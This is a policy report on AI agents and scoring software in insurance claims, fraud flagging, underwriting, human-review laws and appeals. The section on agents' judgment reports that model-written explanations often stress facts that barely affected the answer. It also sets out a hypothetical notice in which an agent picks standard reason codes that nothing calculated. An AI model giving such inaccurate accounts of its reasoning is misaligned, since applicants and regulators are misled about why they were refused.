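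If the software sent the whole file with every question, as in InsClaimBench, the note could still push the model towards finding seepage. But the insurer could remove the note and see which answer changed, so the handler would know to check that finding against the report. Earlier claims can also matter legitimately, for example if the insurer has already paid to replace the same floor. The insurer would then have to add a question about this to the code, and any denial that depended on the answer would list it as a reason.

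## Fraud flags and underwriting refusals

An insurer that suspects fraud usually passes the claim to an investigator and asks for more paperwork before sending any denial notice, while the claimant waits without knowing why. When an insurer refuses to cover an applicant, there is no claim, so the laws on denial notices don't apply and other laws determine what the insurer must explain.

### From signal to score to investigator

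Fraud checks start with signals, which are facts more common in false claims than in honest ones. For example, the customer may have bought the policy a week before the loss, or the invoice may match one from another claim. Software combines the signals into a score, which determines whether the insurer pays at once, takes a closer look or calls in its investigators.

The FRISS Score is one commercial product of this type. The complaint in *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2022), a lawsuit over alleged racial disparities in claims handling, describes it from the vendor's marketing. FRISS combines the insurer's own rules, a model built from thousands of decision trees, a search for suspect phrases, and a map of the links between claims, people and businesses. Its outside data can include crime statistics, social media posts and how urban the neighbourhood is. A claim that scores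 50 or less can go quickly to payment. An adjuster may spend extra time on a claim slightly above 50, and a high score sends the claim to specialists. FRISS recalculates the score at every step, including just before payment, so a claim can come under suspicion weeks after it was filed.

FRISS could already search text and link claims. Language-model agents add the ability to read an ordinary document and notice that it doesn't fit the rest of the file. An agent could compare the date on a roofer's invoice with the date of the storm, or, if its model accepts images, check whether a photograph shows signs of editing.

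If an agent reports that a roofer's invoice predates the storm, an investigator can check the finding by opening the invoice, which she cannot do with a fraud score. But a written suspicion is also more persuasive than a number. A score of 72 leaves her to look for the problem herself, while a paragraph on why the claimant seems dishonest gives her a theory to confirm, even though the roofer may simply have typed the wrong month. The paragraph may also leave out the actual reason for the suspicion, such as a fraud score already in the file.

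### How often the flags are wrong

Insurers rarely publish how many honest people their fraud software flags. Honest people probably make up a large share of those flagged, because most claims are honest. For example, if 2% of 100,000 claims were fraudulent, and the software flagged 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones, it would flag 1,600 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones. About three out of four flagged claims would be honest. Even if the software flagged only 1% of honest claims, 38% of its flags would be mistakes.

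An insurer would struggle to measure its own error rates. It usually learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if someone investigates, so it can't count the fraud it missed. The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, made this point to the NAIC in a 2021 letter that the *Huskey* complaint quotes: "You can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate." If a model flags one group more often, investigators will find more fraud in that group, and a new model trained on their findings will flag that group even more often.

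Investigating a small random sample of unflagged claims would correct this, though it would bother some honest customers. Many insurers do not run even simpler checks. Bailey reports in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* that nearly a third of health insurers in the NAIC's 2025 survey did not regularly test their models for bias.

### Why insurers keep the signals secret

Insurers argue that fraudsters would adapt if they knew which signals trigger a fraud flag. This is a good argument for hiding detection methods. A dishonest claimant who knew that software reads the date stored inside a photograph would change the date.

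The law largely accepts the argument. California's claims regulation lets insurers withhold information that could reveal a fraud investigation and gives them more time to decide. An insurer normally has 40 days to accept or deny a claim after receiving proof of it. It has 80 days if it has a reasonable basis for suspecting fraud, supported by "specific information" that the state's insurance department can review, such as an invoice that predates the storm. A high score from a model with several hundred inputs doesn't seem to qualify. In the United Kingdom, an insurer can withhold personal data if releasing it would be likely to hinder the detection of crime, so a claimant who requests her file may get everything except the fraud score.

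State claims laws still require an insurer that suspects fraud to investigate reasonably and explain a denial. If the insurer alleges fraud in court, it will generally have to prove the fraud.

Claimants can't rebut a suspicion they never hear of. A homeowner could settle the matter with one phone call, if she knew to make it, when her roofer has typed the wrong month or a database has recorded someone else's claims under her name.

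The insurer can avoid much of this conflict by asking about the fact in doubt without revealing the method that raised the doubt. It can ask the homeowner when the roofer came without disclosing that software compares invoice dates with weather records. If its only ground for suspicion is a score, it has no fact to ask about, which is a good reason not to delay a claim for long on a score alone.

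Secrecy does the most harm when the insurer never formally denies the claim. The claimant gets one request for documents after another and may give up without receiving a denial notice or a decision they could appeal. If the insurer does refuse, it may cite a different ground, like the filing deadline in the earlier stolen-car example.

A court can still review an insurer's methods in private. In August 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court required State Farm to hand over trade secrets about its claims handling, subject to court review (Rabb, 2026, *State Farm Must Give Up Trade Secrets in Claims Lawsuits*). Private review protects the insurer's methods from fraudsters, but it helps only people who sue.

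### *Huskey v. State Farm*

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, filed a claim for hail damage to her roof in June 2021. She alleges that State Farm took more than a month to reply and that its adjuster declined to inspect the outside of the roof. Nearly four months after she filed, State Farm agreed to pay for interior repairs only. By the time she sued in December 2022, she had discussed the claim with State Farm 20 to 30 times, and leaks had damaged her kitchen and two bathrooms.

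Her complaint relies on a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states.

| | White policyholders (%) | Black policyholders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Received payment within a month | 39 | 30 |
| Had to send extra documents | 46 | 64 |
| Needed three or more contacts with staff | 49 | 58 |

According to the complaint, chance would produce gaps this large less than 5% of the time for payment, less than 1% for documents and less than 10% for contacts. The figures compare what people reported without adjusting for the type or size of the damage, which could explain part of the gaps. YouGov also asked how each claim ended, and the complaint reports no racial gap there. Huskey alleges harm from extra suspicion and delay, which a denial notice would not have explained.

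The survey cannot show that software caused the gaps. Huskey's lawyers allege that FRISS or similar software caused them by relying on data that stand in for race. In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall found that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's practices and the disparities, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). She let the case continue under a part of the Fair Housing Act that bans discrimination in housing-related services, and dismissed claims under two other parts. A judge at this stage assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding of bias.

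The case then moved to discovery, where each side must hand over evidence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* reproduces a February 2024 order in which a magistrate judge said that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any such tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools first. That spring the court paused the plaintiffs' subpoenas to seven outside companies, including the claims-software vendor Duck Creek, while it considered State Farm's request for a protective order. In January 2025 it granted the request but left the plaintiffs free to try again, and it denied most of their motion to obtain more evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025).

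Discovery was still going on in February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued. The court had not yet certified the case as a class action on behalf of other Black policyholders. State Farm denies the allegations. The complaint describes software made up of predictive models and text searches, not language-model agents.

Mahon Scoles (2026) argues in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* that some lawyers overstate the risk of companies using trade secrecy to keep AI evidence out of court. The harder step, on this view, comes earlier, when plaintiffs must gather enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. *Huskey* partly supports this, because the plaintiffs got past that step with a survey of about 800 people, which a single claimant with a delayed payment could hardly arrange. But the case's slow progress since then suggests that discovery is a serious obstacle too.

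### Agents in underwriting

Brokers send applications to commercial insurers as submissions, which are bundles of forms, loss records and inspection reports. AIG, a large US insurer, has used a generative AI tool called AIG Assist on them since late 2024. The tool extracts the data and highlights the main risks, according to Coverager's *AIG to roll out AIG Assist across Lexington by end of 2025*. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at AIG* adds that the tool compares each submission with the kinds of risk AIG wants and ranks them for review, whereas underwriters used to take them in order of arrival.

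AIG reports that in the mid-sized property business of its Lexington subsidiary, the number of submissions that received a quote rose by 30%, the time to produce a quote fell by 55%, and the binding of submissions, meaning that the insurer commits to the cover, rose by about 40% (Musselwhite, 2026, *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution*). Lexington had received more than 370,000 submissions by February 2026, against a goal of 500,000 by 2030, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG's Zaffino* (2026).

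Peter Zaffino gave these figures to investors while he was AIG's chief executive. AIG announced in September that he was leaving for Palantir (Hemenway, 2026, *AIG Executive Chair and Former CEO Zaffino Set to Exit for Palantir*). Palantir is building the next version of the system with AIG and Anthropic. None of the figures measures whether the tool ranks the right submissions first.

In the next version, one agent will extract data, another will compare the risk with AIG's underwriting guidelines, a third will compare the price with the company's targets, and a fourth will combine their findings for the underwriter. AIG was testing such agents in May 2026 and says human oversight will remain essential. Other insurers are trying similar agents, which flag anomalies and missing information before a person decides, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance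 Giants*.

Ranking submissions can shut out customers without anyone deciding to refuse them. If underwriters have time to quote on only 300 of 500 submissions, the 200 ranked lowest get no offer, and the insurer has no refusal to explain. AIG now quotes on more submissions than before, so fewer customers may be left without a response, but the tool could still rank certain types of business last every time.

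### What insurers must tell people they refuse

AIG's customers here are businesses, but most laws on explaining underwriting decisions protect individuals. Those laws would matter if a home, car or life insurer used agents in the same way. In the EU, life and health underwriting also falls under the AI Act's high-risk rules, as described earlier.

The main federal law in the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires an insurer to send an adverse action notice if it refuses or cancels cover, raises the price or worsens the terms because of a consumer report, such as a credit report or a claims-history report from a data company. The notice must name the company that supplied the report and tell the person that this company did not make the decision, that they can get a free copy of the report within 60 days, and that they can dispute errors. It must also give any credit score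 used and the main factors that lowered it. But the law defines a credit score as a lender's tool for predicting credit behaviour, so a score that predicts insurance losses is probably exempt. An applicant may therefore not learn which information in the report counted against her.

In *Safeco Insurance v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court read "based on" in this law as requiring causation. It held that an insurer owes the notice only if the report was a necessary condition of the higher price, meaning that the price would have been lower if the insurer had not considered the report. Courts hearing ERISA cases have rarely applied a similar test to denials.

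State laws go further in requiring insurers to give reasons. A model law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, which many states have followed, requires an insurer that acts on credit information to describe up to four factors that most influenced the decision. The standard explanations that credit bureaus supply meet this requirement, but a phrase such as "poor credit history" does not.

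The NAIC's model privacy act, in force in a minority of states, covers underwriting decisions regardless of the information they are based on. The insurer must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. If the applicant asks within 90 business days, the insurer must also provide the information supporting those reasons and the names of the institutions that supplied it. The insurer may withhold some information when it reasonably suspects fraud, so the secrecy around suspicious claims extends to applications.

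New York's insurance regulator has gone furthest on AI. In Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, on underwriting and pricing, it expects a refusal notice to detail all the information on which the insurer based its decision, including the specific source. An insurer could not meet this expectation by finding a valid ground afterwards, and it can't excuse a vague reason by pointing to a vendor's trade secrets. It should also tell applicants whether it uses AI systems or outside data about them. The letter interprets existing law and does not create new law.

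Colorado's rules focus more on bias than on explanation. Senate Bill 21-169 of 2021 bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or models that rely on it, to discriminate unfairly by race or other protected traits. The law covers claims management as well as underwriting, so in principle it applies to fraud scores. The governance regulation took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and since October 2025 it has also covered private car insurers and health benefit plans, though not home insurers. Companies must document their models and check them for discrimination. They must also have a process for answering consumers' questions that gives people enough information to act on an adverse decision, but the regulation does not prescribe a list of reasons.

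### How a scoring model produces reasons

Insurers that use scoring models usually explain refusals with reason codes, which are standard phrases attached to the factors that lowered an applicant's score the most. For example, a hypothetical home insurer scores applicants on four factors, adds up the points and refuses anyone below 250.

| Factor | Applicant | Points | Best possible | Lost against best | Average | Lost against average |
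|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the past five years | Two | 40 | 120 | 80 | 105 | 65 |
| Age of roof | 22 years | 35 | 90 | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| Late payments on credit report | One | 60 | 75 | 15 | 72 | 12 |
| Distance to fire station | 3 km | 50 | 60 | 10 | 40 | −10 |
| Total | | 185 | 345 | 160 | 262 | 77 |

The applicant scores 185, and the insurer refuses her. To find the reasons, it subtracts her points on each factor from the best possible points and ranks the factors by the difference. Her earlier claims rank first, with 80 points lost, and her roof ranks second, with 55. If the insurer compares her with the average applicant instead, the late payment ranks second instead of her roof. In both calculations the losses add up exactly to the gap between her score and the one it is compared with, so the insurer has to choose which comparison to report.

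She also can't learn from the codes how to get insured. She can't undo her past claims, but she can replace the roof. That would raise her score only to 240, and the insurer would refuse her again. With a new roof and a clean credit record she would reach 255 and get the policy, but a notice listing only the top two reasons, measured against the best possible score, would not mention the late payment.

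The federal notice requirement might not cover the late payment either. Even with perfect credit she would have scored only 200, so the credit report was not a necessary condition of the refusal. If she had listed the earlier claims on the application form herself, the insurer would not have needed a consumer report for them. Under *Safeco*'s reasoning, it might then owe her no notice, even though the late payment cost her 15 points.

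### Why this fails for an agent's judgment

Despite these weaknesses, reason codes come from the same arithmetic as the decision. An agent that reads a submission and recommends a refusal has no score from which to derive reasons. It might write "ageing roof, adverse loss history, limited evidence of maintenance", which looks like a list of reason codes, but no calculation connects these phrases to the result. In the tests by Matton and colleagues described earlier, models' explanations often stressed facts that had hardly affected the answer.

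The insurer could estimate what each fact contributed by removing it and running the agent again, as in the burst pipe example. It would first have to decide what counts as one fact. A scoring model has a fixed list of inputs, but in a submission the roof may appear in an inspection report, two photographs and an email, and the wording of the email may also affect the decision. The estimates would vary from run to run and would not necessarily sum to a meaningful total.

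If an insurer took the shortcut of having the agent pick the closest phrases from the standard list, the applicant would get a notice that looked exactly like one from a scoring model. Neither she nor a regulator could tell from it that nothing had been calculated.

As with claims, it would be safer to have the agent only extract facts and leave the decision to the scoring model. The reason codes would then be as reliable as before, if the facts were right. If the agent misread a 12-year-old roof as 22 years old, the notice would cite "age of roof", and the owner might conclude that the insurer turns down 12-year-old roofs. She would spot the mistake if the notice read "age of roof: 22 years". Under the NAIC's model privacy act she could get that figure, but only if she thought to ask.

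## Laws that require a human to decide, and what review achieves

Anyone who checked an agent's notes against the inspection report would see that the agent had misread a 12-year-old roof as 22 years old. Many US states now require a person to make that kind of check before an insurer refuses coverage, though almost only for medical care. More than a dozen states have rules on AI in coverage decisions, and seven passed new ones in 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a guide from a conference organiser. Most of these laws let software approve care but not refuse it alone. They differ considerably in what they require of the human reviewer.

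### The laws of 2024 and 2025

California's SB 1120 has applied since January 2025, and Maryland and Washington have copied whole passages of it. Under the law (State of California, *California SB 1120*, 2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do that, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. The ban covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so it applies even to programs that an insurer might argue are too simple to be AI. The same section of California law entitles the requesting doctor to the name and direct phone number of the professional responsible for the denial.

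Four more states followed in 2025. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) has the same ban but does not limit it to medical necessity. Insurers there must also tell the regulator every quarter whether they used software in making denials.

Nebraska's ban is weaker because it only prohibits using AI as the "sole basis" of a denial. But the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) has the broadest disclosure duty of the five. Insurers must tell the regulator, doctors, patients and the public if they use AI in utilization review. The bill also prohibits rewarding or penalising individual reviewers for how many denials they issue, and paying review companies by their volume of denials, which would rule out the payment method in Medicare's WISeR trial.

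Texas has the strictest wording. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* bars software from making a denial "wholly or partly". An early draft would have barred it even from suggesting or recommending one. A physician who refuses care on an agent's recommendation has arguably let the agent make part of the decision. An insurer would answer that the legislature considered banning recommendations and chose not to. Texas also exempts software for administrative support and fraud detection.

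The Arizona Legislature began with a House text that barred AI from denying any claim involving medical judgment, but the law it passed, *House Bill 2175* (2025), does not mention AI. It requires the insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. That limit covers a nurse's recommendation as well as an AI agent's. The law is one of the few that describe what the human reviewer has to do.

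### The laws of 2026

Utah adopted Arizona's approach. Its *S.B. 319* requires the reviewer to use independent medical judgment and insurers to disclose their use of AI to the regulator and on their websites, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

In Washington, the denial notice must give the credentials and specialties of the professional who had "clinical oversight" of the decision. That person may be a supervisor who never opened the file. The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) also requires larger insurers to report each year what percentage of their prior authorization denials were "aided by artificial intelligence". It doesn't define "aided", so one insurer might count every request that software sorted, while another might count only those where software recommended refusal.

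Alabama's law resembles California's but has a weaker enforcement clause. Under the Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026), a qualified health professional must make every denial, but an insurer can satisfy this and the law's other requirements with a signed statement from its representative, who may rely on internal policies and on what software vendors say. The regulator can still investigate if it suspects that an insurer ignored patients' records, and can fine repeat offenders up to $5,000 or suspend their licence. The original bill required insurers to tell patients about AI, but the final act requires disclosure only in the insurer's policies and procedures.

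The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) is the most useful for reconstructing a decision later. It requires the software to produce and keep audit logs, and it requires insurers to tell the state at which points they use AI, who reviews its output and whether a human must approve a denial.

Indiana's law concerns downcoding, in which an insurer pays a medical bill at a lower rate than the doctor billed. The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) requires "an employee or contractor of the insurer" to review the medical record, and that person could be a billing clerk. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* by Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) and a summary by RISE Health both describe the law more strictly, as requiring review by a health professional.

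| State | Who must make or review the denial | What insurers must disclose | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Physician or other competent licensed professional | AI use, in policies open on request; reviewer's name, to the doctor | January 1, 2025 |
| Maryland | Health professional; software may not deny | AI use in denials, to the regulator | October 1, 2025 |
| Nebraska | Physician, or in some cases a clinical peer | AI use, to regulator, doctors, patients and public | January 1, 2026 |
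| Texas | A person; software may not decide even "partly" | Screening criteria, in the notice | Plans issued or renewed from January 1, 2026 |
| Washington | Physician or other licensed professional | Reviewer's credentials, in the notice; share of AI-aided denials, to the regulator | June 11, 2026 |
| Arizona | Insurer's medical director | Nothing about AI | July 1, 2026 |
| Indiana | Any employee or contractor (downcoding only) | AI use in downcoding and prior authorization denials | July 1, 2026 |
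| Alabama | Physician or other competent professional | AI use, in policies and procedures | October 1, 2026 |
| Colorado | Licensed clinician or other competent professional | AI use and human oversight, to the state | January 1, 2027 |
| Utah | Reviewer using independent medical judgment | AI use, to the regulator and online | January 1, 2027 |

Iowa and Georgia passed similar laws in 2026, and Illinois passed one on downcoding that takes effect in 2028. A Louisiana bill would have done more for claimants than any law in the table. It would have required that patients who appealed receive copies of every document relevant to the AI's part in the decision, and it would have kept AI out of the second review, but the state Senate withdrew it in May.

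### Denials outside these laws

Most of these laws apply only when the insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. In KFF's marketplace figures, administrative reasons accounted for five times as many denials. If an agent rejects a claim because a referral is missing, most of the laws in the table don't require a clinician to review it.

The stated reason for a denial can determine whether a human has to review the case. Suppose an agent finds two valid grounds for refusing to cover a knee operation, a medical objection and a missing form. If it cites only the missing form, the insurer may not need a clinician to review the denial. The patient would then send the form and only afterwards learn of the medical objection.

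Home, car and life insurance are mostly outside these laws too. Florida came closest to including them. Its HB 527 would have covered most insurers, health maintenance organisations and workers' compensation, and a House subcommittee approved it by 18 votes to 0 in December 2025. According to a staff analysis, the Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), the bill would have required a qualified person to analyse each claim independently of any software, check the software's output and then decide. The insurer would have had to record who made the decision, the date and time, and the basis for it, including anything the software contributed.

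The notice would also have had to state that AI was not the sole basis for the denial. Claimants would have learned little from that statement, since an insurer could print it on every letter whether the software had supplied 1% or 99% of the case for refusal. The internal records would have been more useful.

The bill failed in March 2026. Insurers object to similar health bills mainly because of cost and inconsistency. In *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (Tahir and Sausser, 2026), Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, a trade group, says that dealing with a patchwork of laws takes time away from getting patients care. AHIP, a larger trade group, opposed a Rhode Island bill and wants one national policy. The complaint about inconsistency is fair for disclosure, where the table shows nearly ten different duties. It is weaker for human review, because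 an insurer could satisfy that part of nearly every law in the table by having a competent clinician make every medical denial using independent judgment.

#### Self-insured employers

The largest gap in health insurance is in self-insured employer plans, which ERISA prevents states from regulating as insurance. In these plans, employers pay for their workers' care from their own funds and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Most Americans with coverage through a job are in one. Two patients in Seattle could have the same insurer's card and be refused the same operation by the same software, but have different rights because only one of their employers is self-insured.

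The federal claims regulation under ERISA requires a plan to consult a health professional with suitable training when a claimant appeals a denial based on medical judgment. It does not require this for the first denial, and many patients never appeal.

State laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage either. It has its own federal rules on software and medical denials. CMS considered but did not adopt further rules on AI for 2026, and RISE Health thinks this encouraged the states to act.

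### The federal order against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at most state regulation of AI. Tahir and Sausser report that, under the order, the administration proposes to sue states whose rules it considers excessive and to withhold some federal funds from them, with exceptions for areas such as protecting children.

Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, thinks a challenge to the order would very likely succeed. The power to override state law generally belongs to Congress, and by February 2026 Congress had twice considered barring states from regulating AI and declined. Even a general federal law on AI might not override state insurance law, because under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 federal statutes do not normally do so unless they specifically concern insurance.

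So far the order has not stopped states from passing these laws. Half of the laws in the table date from after it, including some passed by Republican legislatures in Alabama, Indiana and Utah. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis, also a Republican, proposed limits on AI in claims in defiance of the president's approach. Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado's Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted* (2026) mentions federal litigation involving Colorado's AI rules but treats the state's new insurance law separately. The order does not repeal any state law, so insurers must comply with each one unless a court blocks it. The threat to funding may still discourage states that have not yet acted.

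### Whether a sign-off changes anything

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, doubts that these laws will do much. Most of the ones he has seen require a human to sign off on what the software proposes but don't specify how much review is enough. He told Tahir and Sausser that, over time, people tend to get a little lazy and approve whatever the computer suggests.

Supporters of these laws mostly base their arguments on responsibility. Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, said that only physicians should deny care because they have "taken an oath to do no harm", according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). Her law, however, also allows other licensed professionals to deny care. Josh Becker, who sponsored California's law, said that an algorithm "cannot fully understand a patient's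 unique medical history or needs", the Mountain View Voice reported. Colorado's legislature declared that the people who deny care should be accountable for their decisions.

These arguments explain why a clinician should decide, but Schwarcz doubts that a clinician who signs is deciding. Accountability could address his doubt if reviewers expected someone to check their work. A doctor whose name and phone number go to the patient's surgeon has much more reason to know the file than a reviewer in Alabama, whose employer can meet the law's requirements with a signed statement.

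Some of the statutes partly address Schwarcz's point. California and Washington list what the reviewer must consider, and Arizona and Utah require independent judgment. But they don't set a minimum review time per file or make insurers report how often reviewers overrule the software.

### Experiments on people who review software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested for it by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and deliberately wrong for 12 of the other 40.

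The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the software's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 45%. All of them could see the scan, and no employer was saving money on their answers. Rating a scan means choosing among several categories, so the figures would not carry over directly to a decision to approve or refuse a claim. But the order of events resembles claims work, where reviewers come to trust software because it is usually right, and then it makes a mistake.

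Human reviewers can also catch a system's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. A technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, so they could notice when the score didn't fit it.

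An agent's written reasons may make its errors harder for a reviewer to catch. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Adding explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. A handler who reads a paragraph on why a leak must have been gradual may therefore be easier to mislead than one who sees only the word "refuse". But if the paragraph cites a plumber's report, the handler can at least check that report.

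One remedy for overreliance on AI is to make people think before they agree with it. In an experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs that do this, including one that asked people to decide before they saw the AI's answer. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them least, so an insurer that chose its software by staff satisfaction would probably reject them.

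None of these experiments involved insurance, and none included the employer's targets that claims reviewers work under. Those targets would probably make it more tempting to agree with the system.

### What makes review real

Time is the easiest condition to check. A reviewer who handles 60 refusals in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which might be enough for a short file and a familiar rule. At 400 a day, she has 72 seconds. Plaintiffs allege that Cigna spent 1.2 seconds per claim, which is too short to open a record. Florida's bill would have required insurers to store the time of every decision, so an examiner could have calculated these figures without relying on anyone's memory.

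A reviewer also needs the patient's or policyholder's own documents, since the hotline staff could catch bad scores only because they had other information about the case. An agent's summary of the file can't replace those documents, because if the agent overlooked the plumber's letter, the summary will omit it too.

A reviewer's freedom to disagree depends on the consequences of disagreeing. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification and a manager's approval, a tired reviewer will agree. Nebraska's ban on rewarding denials removes one pressure on reviewers, but insurers could still judge them by speed, which also favours agreement.

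To judge whether human review works, regulators can compare how often reviewers overrule the software with how often the software is wrong, since reviewers should rarely overrule accurate software. The best models in *InsClaimBench* were wrong on about 20% of payout decisions. If an agent were wrong on 20% of its proposed denials and reviewers overruled 1% of those denials, they would be catching at most one error in twenty. If the agent were wrong on only 1%, reviewers with the same overrule rate might be catching every error.

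An insurer can tell these cases apart by giving each of, say, 200 proposed refusals to two clinicians, one who sees the agent's recommendation and one who sees only the record. Suppose the first group approves 4 and the second approves 30. The recommendation then seems to be turning 26 approvals into refusals. Clinicians also disagree with one another, so a third group should review the same files without the recommendation. If it also approves about 30, the difference is unlikely to come from who reviewed the files.

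## Appeals and regulators' examinations

An insurer that tests its reviewers as described above has little reason to publish a bad result. Without going to court, outsiders can find wrong denials mainly through claimants' appeals and state regulators' examinations of insurers.

### The stages of an appeal

A first appeal usually goes back to the insurer, where someone who did not make the original decision reviews the claim. The denial notice is the claimant's best guide, because her appeal has to answer the reason it gives. If that reason is missing therapy records, a letter about her knee pain would probably fail, even if it were true.

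If the insurer denies the claim again, people in most private US health plans can ask an independent reviewer to decide a dispute about medical judgment, and the insurer has to accept the result. A Medicare Advantage plan that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. US homeowners generally have no equivalent, but they can complain to the state insurance department or sue. UK homeowners can take the dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

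The outside reviewer normally makes a new decision about whether the care is necessary. This helps the patient, but a false reason in the original notice can go unnoticed. The same happens if the insurer pays at the first stage of appeal, because nobody then has much reason to ask why it refused.

### What happened to 4.1 million denials

Medicare Advantage plans are the best source of appeal figures because they must report their prior authorization decisions to CMS. The 2024 column below comes from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The 2023 column comes from the same analysis and an earlier summary by RISE Health. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

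| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 49.8 million | 52.8 million |
| Denied in full or in part | 3.2 million (6.4%) | 4.1 million (7.7%) |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 81.7% | 80.7% |
| Denials reversed, as a share of all denials | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| Denials upheld on appeal | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Denials never appealed | 88.3% | 88.5% |

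In 2024, plans reversed about 380,000 denials and upheld about 90,000. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million.

Some of the tenth of denials that plans reversed must have been errors, but KFF points out that in other cases the first request may only have lacked a document. If a plan refuses a scan because the doctor forgot to attach an X-ray report, then approves it when the report arrives, the plan made no mistake on the file it had, and the denial notice served its purpose. Plans do not report why they reversed denials, so the figures mix these cases with ones where a reviewer misread the record. CMS is collecting more detailed figures by plan and type of service in a pilot, and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027.

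### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The share of appeals that succeed would give the error rate for all denials only if patients appealed at random. They are more likely to appeal when they expect to win, when the care is expensive, and when somebody has time to do the paperwork. People sometimes still treat the success rate of appeals as the overall error rate, as the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict do with a figure of 90%.

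The overturn rate reveals little. In a hypothetical example, two insurers each issue 1,000 denials and receive 115 appeals, of which 93 succeed, as in the 2024 figures. Every appeal is decided correctly.

| | Wrong denials | Wrong denials appealed | Correct denials appealed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 200 | 93 of 200 | 22 of 800 | 81% |
| Insurer B | 800 | 93 of 800 | 22 of 200 | 81% |

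Two insurers could publish the same appeal overturn rate even if one in five of insurer A's denials were wrong and four in five of insurer B's were. This would happen if A's patients mostly appealed the incorrect denials while B's patients appealed at random.

Reviewing a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed them, avoids the problem. The inspector general of the US health department did this with denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage companies issued during one week in June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is much closer to insurer A than to insurer B. But the sample predates language-model agents, so the figure may no longer hold.

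Overturn rates also differ greatly between companies. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials that its Medicare Advantage members appealed, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 51.0%. The rate alone does not show how carefully a company makes its initial decisions, because it also depends on how willing reviewers are to reverse them.

Since March 2026, insurers have had to publish some of these percentages themselves. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them for 2025. Large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% on the federal marketplace. These figures cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% does not show a trend. The inspector general has suggested that automatic outside review pushes Medicare Advantage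 plans to review their own denials more carefully, which might explain part of the gap between the programmes. Insurers do not have to publish the number of appeals, so a company that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

The overturn rate would be more useful for comparing denials within one company. If an insurer reported separate rates for denials that software recommended and for other denials, a large gap would deserve investigation, although it might only reflect differences in the kinds of cases the software handles. Maryland's quarterly reports on software in denials could be extended to include these rates.

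### Appeals that software writes

Only about one in nine Medicare Advantage denials is appealed, probably in part because writing an appeal takes work. Language models reduce that work. Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health draft appeal letters from the denial and the patient's details, and a general chatbot can produce similar letters.

A service's success rate is weak evidence that its letters help, because its users have already chosen to appeal. In Medicare Advantage, a service that won 80% of its appeals would do no better than other people who appeal. A fair test would offer the tool to a random half of patients with denials and compare how many in each half received the care they had been denied.

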